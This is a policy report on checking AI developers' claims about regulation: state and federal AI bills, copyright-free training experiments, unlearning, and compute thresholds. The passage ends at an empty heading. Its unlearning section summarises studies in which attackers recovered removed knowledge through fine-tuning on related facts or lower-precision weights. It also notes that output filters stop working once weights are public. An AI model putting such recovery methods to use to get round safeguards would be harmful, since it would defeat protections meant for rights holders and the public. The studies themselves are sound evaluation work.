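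OpenAI's other conduct points to a political difference. It wrote to lawmakers on August 18 and 19 urging them to copy Illinois, and later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). On September 15 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including third-party audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). An official should ask OpenAI whether it also accepts that bill's requirement that licensed verifiers continually assess the largest developers, because accepting it would leave OpenAI little basis for arguing that a review every four months is too much.

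Google instead objected that no testing standards exist yet, which leaves results and compliance uncertain. The amendment's dates give this objection some support. Evaluations would be compulsory from January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish standards. A developer might have to commission three evaluations in the meantime. The first could come due before the developer had published the risk report that evaluators are supposed to review, since that report is not due until 180 days after the act takes effect.

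A later start date, to wait for the attorney general's standards, would only partly meet Google's objection, because the standards would cover evaluators' qualifications and not their methods. Two evaluators could still use different tests and get results that could not be compared. But a company would comply by hiring a qualified evaluator, giving it access and publishing a link to the report, even if the results were bad. Google's claim about results is therefore stronger than its claim about compliance. Google had also given METR access to its internal models earlier in 2026 without waiting for a state standard.

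None of these differences is clearly technical. All three companies sell access to closed models, and neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly said that outsiders can't evaluate these models.

The bill has not yet become law. The House version has no AI provisions, and a conference committee has been trying to reconcile the two texts since July 30, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the six negotiators. They had not agreed by December 3, and the bill dies unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her own proposal, must also approve it. If the provisions fail for lack of time, their failure won't be evidence about whether the evaluations were workable.

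### Open weights, closed weights and SB 1047

Meta, which opposed SB 1047, did have different technology, since it published the weights of its main models. In 2024 it told Senator Wiener that the bill would endanger the open-source models that startups use and relied on standards that did not exist. A developer that publishes weights has a much harder time meeting a duty to guard against harm from altered copies. Anthropic thought the amended bill's burdens were probably manageable, but it kept its own weights private, so its view could not refute Meta's on this point.

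An official would still have to check which duties the problem affected. The final bill's shutdown duty covered only models that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall copies from other people's computers. It would, however, have had to take reasonable care that those copies did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Meta's objection was therefore strong against the duty of care but weak against the shutdown duty. The lack of standards put Meta at no greater technical disadvantage than OpenAI or Anthropic.

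Google also wrote to Wiener, saying that some provisions were not technically feasible and would punish developers who had acted responsibly. Google's leading models, like Anthropic's, were closed, so the two companies' views on feasibility conflict more directly. The official could have asked Google to name the clauses it couldn't meet, then asked Anthropic's engineers how they would meet them.

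Elon Musk, who owns xAI, took the other side, writing on August 26, 2024, that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. He said that for over 20 years he had advocated regulating AI like any product that could endanger the public. The bill would have bound xAI if it trained a large enough model, so his support went partly against his own interest, but he was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, which opposed the bill. His post is poor evidence about compliance because he did not discuss how any duty would work and xAI had not yet published a safety framework.

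### The employees' letter

On September 9, 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote, in their personal capacities, that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

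The claim about feasibility is the most useful to an official, because people who had built or tested models could make it from experience. The warning about future risks is a forecast that draws on their work but goes beyond it. Their views on whether the tests were appropriate and whether Newsom should sign are preferences.

Even the feasibility claim was broad, since the letter described no particular test and gave no figures for time or staff. A company may be able to test for severe harms but unable to specify the tests before training, as Anthropic had complained in July. The employees did not discuss the clause on specifying tests, the audits or the 72-hour reports. They contradicted the claim that testing was impossible, but not the claim that one of the bill's deadlines was too short.

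The signers were also a small, self-selected share of the several thousand people who worked at these companies, so the letter can't show what most engineers thought. An official would learn more by separately asking three signers who had run dangerous-capability tests at different companies how they would carry out a disputed clause.

Employees' interests differ from their employers', which can make their views more or less reliable. Many own shares in the company and may lose money if a rule reduces its value, so their support for a rule is more credible and their opposition less so. But some joined because they already believed that AI could be catastrophic, and may support almost any safety bill. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, criticized its opposition to SB 1047 in August 2024 and said they had left because they lost trust in the company. They could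 describe what they had seen there, but their loss of trust gave them a reason to judge the company harshly, and their knowledge of its tests was becoming outdated.

### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill is a good reason for officials not to treat the company as a neutral expert, even though it often accepts rules that other developers object to. Politico obtained the confidential text and published it on October 16, 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

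TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* takes its headline from the draft's harm threshold, which is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same numbers. The draft and the Act differ more in who may evaluate a model, who decides whether to block it, and whether officials can raise the standards later.

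| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | A line at 10^25 operations and a $500 million revenue test |
| Evaluators | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers; competent but unlicensed auditors for yearly audits | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a hearing and court review | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
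| Later standards | Officials can set minimum requirements by rule | Officials cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State law | Overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar, and also stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The coverage figures come from Rijo (2026), *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. If a developer must meet both tests to be covered, the draft would miss a company that spends billions on training but earns less than $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's higher duties would cover that company if it earned more than $50 million.

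*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main criticisms of the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An official can examine this forecast about incentives without knowing how a model works. Evidence from financial auditing, where companies also choose and pay their auditors, might help.

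Licensing doesn't fully separate the draft from rules that safety advocates like, though. The Massachusetts amendment tells the attorney general only to explore licensing, and evaluators would certify their own independence. Even the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) doesn't require a license for its yearly audits. It requires only that auditors show competence and have no financial interest in the developer. Encode, an advocacy group that backs the Massachusetts provisions, was among the draft's fiercest critics. Its position is consistent, because Massachusetts would let officials set qualifications and fund evaluators, while the Anthropic draft would freeze the federal rules and override the states' own. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal regime that can change.

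The test for blocking a model matters more for technical disputes. The FRONTIER Act would require only a preliminary finding for a 45-day suspension. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify it if the developer sought a hearing (Lori Trahan's office). Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove its case to a judge first. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

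A judge might correct an official's technical mistake or stop an administration from punishing a company it dislikes. But the developer would usually know more about the model than anyone else in the courtroom, and the government would have to overcome that disadvantage before it could act. If the risk was imminent, the time spent arguing the case could also matter a great deal. Anthropic's engineering experience can't settle which danger deserves more weight.

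Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder than it is today for a court to restrict a frontier model. Whether he is right depends on what existing law allows, which lawyers can dispute. His organization co-sponsored California's SB 53, one of the laws the draft would override, so he too has a stake. Hashim opposes the draft but acknowledges that its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

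Anthropic had business reasons to fear an administration with wide powers. In June, when it published the policy framework behind the draft, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A federal export control directive had also led it to take two models offline. Anthropic may sincerely believe that courts would decide better, but it also has much to gain from letting them decide.

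Anthropic's position on state law is hard to reconcile with its praise for Massachusetts. In June it wanted state rules to survive unless Congress matched or exceeded the rigor of its own framework (Quartz, 2026). In August it praised Massachusetts for going further than other states. Yet its leaked draft of a federal bill, last edited on September 29, would override state laws on third-party evaluation. A company can want strong state rules only until Congress acts, but then the strength of the federal replacement matters. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promised rewrite.

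### When rivals agree

Public splits like these are fairly rare, and agreement among developers is often harder to interpret. A joint letter may contain only what every company would sign, or it may include a claim that one company insisted on and the others didn't care enough to remove. An official who receives one can send each member the same short questions and ask whether any company refused to sign.

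Developers also share an interest in secrecy, so their agreement that a document is too sensitive to publish is little evidence that it is. Someone without that interest has to see the document to check the claim. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacted a report would have to explain the redaction and send the full version to the Commerce Department. In Massachusetts, the outside evaluators would judge whether redactions to the risk report were appropriate.

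Support from a large company can mislead in the opposite direction. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many rivals already followed. A duty adds little burden for a company that already does the work, but may add a lot for one that doesn't. The $500 million threshold in Massachusetts would protect startups, so any such burden would fall on large rivals with smaller safety teams. Anthropic's acceptance is good evidence that a well-prepared company can comply. An official who wants to know whether a start date is realistic should question the least prepared company the rule would cover.

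### Protecting staff who disagree

Employees are less likely to correct their company's account if speaking out could cost them money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. While such agreements are in force, an official can't infer much from former employees' silence about a company's claim.

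California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, but legislators removed contractors from that protection before passing the bill, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's review. Developers often use contractors to test models, so some of the people best placed to contradict a claim about testing have less protection. The law also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster may therefore be unprotected, even if they know that a reporting duty would be easy to meet.

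The Massachusetts amendment uses the same definition. It would ban contracts that stop those employees from making protected disclosures, and ban discrimination against "any person" who has made one. The second ban might cover contractors, though a court would have to decide who can make a disclosure under the law. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including employees, report safety incidents confidentially, but none of the nine sections that Trahan's office summarizes is about protecting whistleblowers. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies called such protection important but left it out of their minimum demands.

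Whistleblower laws also deal mostly with danger and lawbreaking, so they may not protect an engineer who simply thinks the company's letter exaggerates how much work a 72-hour report takes. A committee that wants to hear from such an engineer could ask the company to release named staff from confidentiality for a few specific questions, promise in writing not to punish them for their answers, and let them speak without its lobbyists in the room.

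## Testing a claim of impossibility by outside experiment

Even a candid engineer can report only what one company has tried. When a developer says that something can't be done, outsiders can sometimes try it themselves. They can train a model without a disputed kind of data, or try to remove a memorized passage from a model whose weights anyone can download. Outside experiments are no help with facts that only the company holds, such as how many staff hours a report took.

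A single successful outside experiment refutes a company's claim that something is impossible. A failed attempt shows much less, since the outside team may have lacked money or skill. An official who commissions a test should therefore expect an unclear result if the company is right.

### Terms to fix before the test

The official should write down the terms before anyone starts training, and ask the developer to accept them. Otherwise either side can change the terms after seeing the scores.

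The claim has to be specific enough that an experiment could show it to be false. "We need copyrighted data" could mean that a company needs it to build any model at all, a good model, or the best model in the world, and each version requires a different test.

The scale of the test depends on the number of weights and on the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads in training. Engineers estimate training compute from both:

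training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The quality bar should name the tests and the largest acceptable shortfall. The fairest comparison is with a second model that differs only in the disputed respect, because models from two different companies differ in dozens of ways. A cost limit is also necessary, because companies sometimes say "impossible" when they mean "not at a price we would pay." An expensive success would disprove only the first claim, while a cheap one would disprove both.

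The terms should also cover help from other models. Developers often use an existing model to write training examples or grade answers. If that model learned from copyrighted text, the new one benefits from the text indirectly.

The official can then state what result would refute the claim. For example, a model with 7 billion weights, trained on one trillion tokens of permitted text for under $1 million, might have to average within two points of its twin on ten named tests. That result would refute the claim only for models of that size.

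### OpenAI's claim to the House of Lords

In 2023 the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked what options existed for building language models without copyrighted data. In written evidence dated December 5, OpenAI (2024) replied that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials." It reasoned that copyright covers nearly every kind of human expression, including blog posts, forum posts, scraps of code and government documents. It added that training only on public domain books and drawings more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs today. The argument has continued, and in 2026 the committee devoted a report to it, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*.

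OpenAI limited its claim to "today's leading" models, so a model that is useful but not leading can't refute it. The phrase "copyrighted materials" is less careful, because it literally includes text that the owner has licensed to OpenAI or to everyone. Most of the dispute concerns text that developers use without permission, and a developer that avoids such text can still use far more than very old books.

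### The Common Pile and its Comma models

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could manage with only public domain and openly licensed text. An open license lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. The team gathered about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court opinions, old books, code, Wikipedia and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They included US government publications because federal employees' writing is in the public domain, although OpenAI's list suggests otherwise.

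Openly licensed text is usually still under copyright, so this experiment tested the version of OpenAI's claim that matters more to authors, rather than its literal wording. The team warned that the data probably included some mislabeled text, because people often repost others' work under a license they have no right to grant.

Cleaning left 1.8 terabytes of text, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the team's ratio of text to tokens. The researchers repeated the better sources up to six times to reach one trillion tokens and trained a model with 7 billion weights, Comma v0.1-1T. They trained a second model on two passes through the same mixture, which repeated some sources as many as 16 times. They expected that a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would have done better.

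The table compares both with models that other developers trained on unlicensed text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
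| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma v0.1-1T had a higher average than all five older models of its size and training length, but its lead came from the two coding tests. Without them, its average was 58.9, a point below Llama 1 and behind four of the five. If nobody had fixed the list of tests in advance, each side could have picked the average it preferred.

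The older models also date from 2023 and 2024, so Comma may owe some of its success to newer training methods. To avoid this problem, a smaller experiment in the same paper compared models with 1.7 billion weights that differed only in their data, each trained on 28 billion tokens. The model trained on Comma's data averaged 40.8, against 43.7 for one trained on FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text. It did slightly better on MMLU but much worse on HellaSwag, perhaps because open collections contain few personal blogs and hobby pages. Avoiding unlicensed text therefore lowered the average score by about three points at this size. Models trained on earlier openly licensed collections averaged between 36.2 and 37.6.

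### A model that stops at 1930

Another team ran something close to the experiment that OpenAI had dismissed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which is out of copyright in the United States. They wanted to study how a model reasons without modern knowledge, not to settle a copyright dispute. They also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and training compute, which talkie-lm offers to other researchers for comparisons in *talkie 13b*.

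On average, talkie scored below its twin. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie was far behind in programming and solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example.

Some of the shortfall came from bad scans. In controlled tests, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from human-transcribed text, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Better scanning could make up that part of the shortfall without changing the law. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

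OpenAI was right that a model limited to very old text lacks much of what people want. Even talkie's chat version had modern help, because its makers used Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

### Opt-outs by site and by work

Some rules let developers use copyrighted text unless the owner opts out. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* called the opt-out measures in the second draft of the EU code "extremely problematic." The providers behind the paper said it was unclear which opt-out standards they would have to follow, and they called opt-outs for individual works "impractical due to the lack of an authoritative rights ownership source."

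Opt-outs for whole websites are easier. An owner can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss public project that obeyed these files even for text that others had collected years earlier. For the one million English and one million non-English sites that contributed the most text, the team checked each available robots.txt file as of January 2025 and deleted the blocked pages from collections going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. The team then trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens.

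The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 on general language tests, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3. On factual tests, Apertus averaged 58.9 and Llama 66.7. These scores don't isolate the effect of the opt-outs, because the models differ in many other ways.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, isolated that effect by comparing two otherwise identical models, each with 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained without data from opted-out sites averaged 42.8 on general knowledge, and the other averaged 42.5. The restricted model led by more than five points on one test, probably by luck, so small differences in either direction mean little. Removing another 1,158 news publishers barely changed the average. The researchers also found losses in medicine, where major publishers had opted out, and in handling facts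 from tables and lists.

News may have mattered so little because copies of articles remained on other sites. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a long run of identical text with New York Times articles. After the team removed every site that had opted out, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the material. An owner who wants to keep a particular article out of training therefore has good reason to want an opt-out that applies to the work wherever it appears.

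These experiments show that site-level opt-outs are workable and, at small scale, do little harm to general ability. The providers hadn't denied this. They wanted owners to express objections in machine-readable form at the point of access, as robots.txt does. The experiments don't answer their complaint about individual works, and a later Apertus report gives it some support. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) added images and audio to the models' training. Some image collections had kept only the address of the hosting service, not the page where the picture appeared, and for these the team recorded that filtering by site was "not technically available." This admission goes against the project's interest, since the project advertises its respect for opt-outs.

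A rule could prevent that problem in new collections by requiring their builders to keep the page address. The missing list of owners is more of an institutional problem than a technical one, since software can find copies of any text it is given. OpenAI told the Lords that it already let creators exclude their images from future training sets for DALL·E, its image generator, but did not explain how it checked who owned them. An official could test the rest of the claim by giving a team 1,000 works with confirmed owners and asking it to delete all copies of them from an open dataset. The team would report how many copies it found, how many unrelated documents it deleted by mistake, and how much the search cost.

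### How far the experiments are from a leading model

The estimates below use the formula above. For Apertus 1.5, they include the original training and the roughly two trillion tokens the team added to the larger model.

| Model | Permitted text | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | Published before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
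| Comma v0.1-2T | Public domain or openly licensed | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Openly available data, minus opted-out sites | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | 70% |

The Comma models refute the claim that a useful model can't be trained without unlicensed text, because they perform comparably to models that researchers and companies were using a year or two earlier. They don't refute OpenAI's claim about leading models, even by the standard of December 2023. By then, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. Comma v0.1-2T scored 49.8%, and the base version of Apertus 1.5 70B scored 67.0% on a somewhat different form of the test.

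Those low scores don't confirm OpenAI's claim either. Llama 2 7B, trained on unlicensed text with a similar budget, did worse on MMLU than Comma v0.1-2T. Apertus trails current models partly for engineering reasons. Xu and colleagues concluded that the first version's largest model had probably used too low a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They then trained the new 70-billion-weight model on half the planned tokens to free computers for their next project. Even so, it scored 84.6 on HumanEval, up from 55.9 for the first version, although the team still excluded sites that had opted out.

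Closing the gap would take computing power and text. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the final training run for Comma v0.1-2T would have cost about $84,000, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost $10 million. Universities can afford the $84,000 run, and a national project like Apertus can afford the $10 million one. Few organizations other than large companies and governments could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, and failed runs and salaries would add to the cost.

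Text is harder to get. The cleaned Common Pile would have to be repeated more than 30 times to supply the 15 trillion tokens that the first Apertus models used, and researchers expect diminishing returns from repeating text so often. The supply is growing, since about half of the datable text appeared after 2020, but a developer that needs more text soon would have to buy licenses or commission new writing. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a typical training set, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. OpenAI had already licensed material from the Associated Press when it wrote to the Lords. For a company that can spend billions, "impossible" may mean that licenses would make the model too expensive or too late.

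The companies that make this claim are therefore among the few that could test it properly, and they could start with smaller models. A developer could train pairs of models at four or five sizes, one of each pair with unlicensed text and one without, and see whether the gap between them shrinks or grows as the models get larger. Levine and colleagues did this with old and modern text. If the gap grew steadily, OpenAI's claim would become much more credible. If it shrank, the company would have to explain why the trend should reverse at the largest sizes. The forecast would still be uncertain, but officials would have better evidence than one sentence in a submission.

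### Removing data from a trained model

The draft EU code would also have required providers to name a contact for copyright complaints. The providers objected that complaints could not replace machine-readable opt-outs because "there is no way to remove data from already-trained models."

Apertus shows why the problem arises even for a careful developer. Xu and colleagues exclude a page from old collections if its owner later opts out. But they built version 1.5 by continuing to train the 1.0 weights, which had been trained on text collected under the opt-outs in place in January 2025. An owner who objected after that date could presumably keep a page out of the new data, but not undo the earlier training on that page.

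Taken literally, the providers' statement is wrong, because a developer can delete the text and retrain the model from scratch. This removes the text's influence completely if no copies remain in the dataset and no other model passes the content on. But retraining costs as much as the original run, so no company would do it for a single complaint. A developer could instead collect complaints and remove all the text they cover the next time it trains from scratch. That would make removal affordable but slow, and even slower if the company, like the Apertus team, builds several versions by updating old weights.

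Approximate unlearning takes much less computation. Engineers fine-tune the existing model to make the unwanted passages less likely, while training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the passages. Nobody can confirm this just by asking the model about them, because it may have learned to avoid answering while retaining the information.

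In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether an attacker who knew some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed could recover others. They fine-tuned the model on the known facts, then asked about facts that no one could infer from them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on information from pretraining. In the same year Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues stored the weights of unlearned models with less precision, which companies often do to run models more cheaply. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general abilities showed 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before this step and 83% after it. Newer methods may hold up better, but a company that relies on one should have to show that it passes both kinds of test.

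Output filtering uses a separate program to compare each answer with a list of protected passages and block close matches, without changing the model's weights. This can work well for a model behind an API, though it may miss a paraphrase. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without the filter.

Developers can also make verbatim copying less likely during the original training. The draft code would have required them to limit overfitting, where a model learns its training text too exactly. The providers called the idea vague, said overfitting was sometimes desirable, and preferred to deal with the risks later. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a method that leaves about 2% of tokens out of the prediction task, so the model is never trained to predict a whole passage. They repeated extracts from old books up to 128 times in the training data and found that the method strongly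 suppressed word-for-word recall, even in the 70-billion-weight model. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce copying at a fairly large scale, though the model can still learn a book's facts and ideas.

The right remedy depends on the complaint. A filter may be enough if a model reproduces an author's paragraphs, but if the author objects to the training itself, only retraining fully answers the complaint. A filter only partly answers a privacy complaint about someone's home address, because it can block the address, but anyone with the weights might still extract it.

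The providers would have been justified in claiming, more narrowly, that no cheap method reliably removes a work from an existing large model. An outside team could refute that claim using a model with public training data. The team would need to train a second model on the same data minus the chosen works, unlearn those works from the original for under 1% of its training cost, and show that attackers recovered no more from the unlearned model than from the second one. General test scores would also have to stay within a point.

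Even if the narrower claim is true, it doesn't justify dropping the complaints contact. A complaint could still lead a company to correct its next dataset, stop its crawler from visiting a site, or add a passage to its output filter.

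## Checking figures that only the developer holds

Outsiders cannot determine by experiment how much compute a company used to train a closed model. The company has that figure in its logs, and several laws use it to determine which models they cover. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures of a kind they had long kept private, and disagreed about which number should trigger limits on a model. An official following the dispute had to ask which number was the right one and how anyone outside the companies could check it.

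### The thresholds in Europe and California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its size, test results and number of users.

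California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and doesn't let any official add a model below it. A state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to enact them.

Both laws count training done after the original run. SB 53 adds the computation for the original run to that for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. The AI Act's recitals include all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, and they mention synthetic data (training material generated by another model). California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a company could honestly arrive at two different totals for the same model.

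| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of passing it | A presumption that the provider can contest | The model is a frontier model, with no exceptions |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| What the duties attach to | The provider, for each model above the threshold | Partly the developer, partly each frontier model |
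| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Outside the definition |

Whether a rule places duties on models or on developers matters for companies that release many models. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single frontier model. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a safety framework. But it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large company that released one frontier model and five non-frontier models would have to publish one framework and one report.

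### How outsiders estimate training compute

Outsiders usually start from the formula used earlier to estimate Comma and Apertus, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Of the six operations for each parameter per token, about two, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate counts only these active parameters. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the European threshold and less than a fifth of the Californian one.

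Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts. If the guesses for each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere between 4.5 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^25. The European threshold falls inside that range, so the estimate couldn't establish whether the AI Act's presumption applied.

Reinforcement learning adds compute that the formula leaves out. Suppose pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. During reinforcement learning, the model generates two trillion tokens of attempted answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on all of them at about six. That adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and puts the model over the threshold, at 1.06 × 10^25. An outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made and how many the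 developer used for training, and companies publish even less about this than about pretraining.

Another way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for a widely used Nvidia chip, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. This method works well for someone with the logs, but anyone else has to guess three or four figures instead of the two that the previous method requires.

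### Most 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the most detailed press account, adds that many had used far fewer, and that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said people often overestimate the compute behind them. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better methods. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also spend it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

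At least one outside estimator quickly changed his figures. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated the first training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models at 3 × 10^26 operations, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. He now guessed 450 billion and 60, which by the formula gives about 7.3 × 10^25. These two moderate changes moved the estimate from three times California's threshold to below it. He had worked out the models' size partly from Anthropic's prices and an assumption about how efficiently its chips ran, and both steps could introduce large errors. His new figure can't corroborate Anthropic's statement, because he chose it to fit that statement.

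Anthropic's word "most" allows for some models having used more, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, probably did. If even one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. The statement covers released models, not the three unreleased ones whose scores appear in Anthropic's charts. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified on social media that the total includes reinforcement learning, as California's definition requires. It is unclear whether the total also includes synthetic data, as the European count would.

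Even so, the disclosure seriously weakens 10^26 as a way of identifying the most capable models. Under SB 53, a company could release a model that led the field without owing a transparency report on it. Critics, including Governor Newsom in his veto message, had questioned such thresholds for years. Sara Hooker, then the head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing the same year, defended compute as a first filter for deciding which models officials should examine more closely. The disclosure weakens that defense less, because a threshold used as a filter can be lowered. The European threshold is 10^25, so it would catch all of these models unless some used less compute than that.

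A lower threshold would also need regular revision. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 let a developer reach the same ability with about a third of the compute. If that happened every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. backslashN was pessimistic about proposed international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon come from clusters too small to monitor. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which nobody knows.

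Anthropic had reasons both to withhold these figures and to disclose them. The disclosure was in part against its interest, because it showed rivals how efficiently Anthropic trains and gave legislators a reason to extend duties to models that are now exempt from some of them. But 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, so the figures support a request it had already made. A lower threshold would also cover more of its rivals' models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it benefits if investors learn that it can reach the frontier cheaply. An official can reasonably believe that most of the models fell below 10^26, since evaluators and hundreds of employees could contradict a false claim. The official shouldn't be as confident about any particular model's total, which Anthropic didn't give.

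### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

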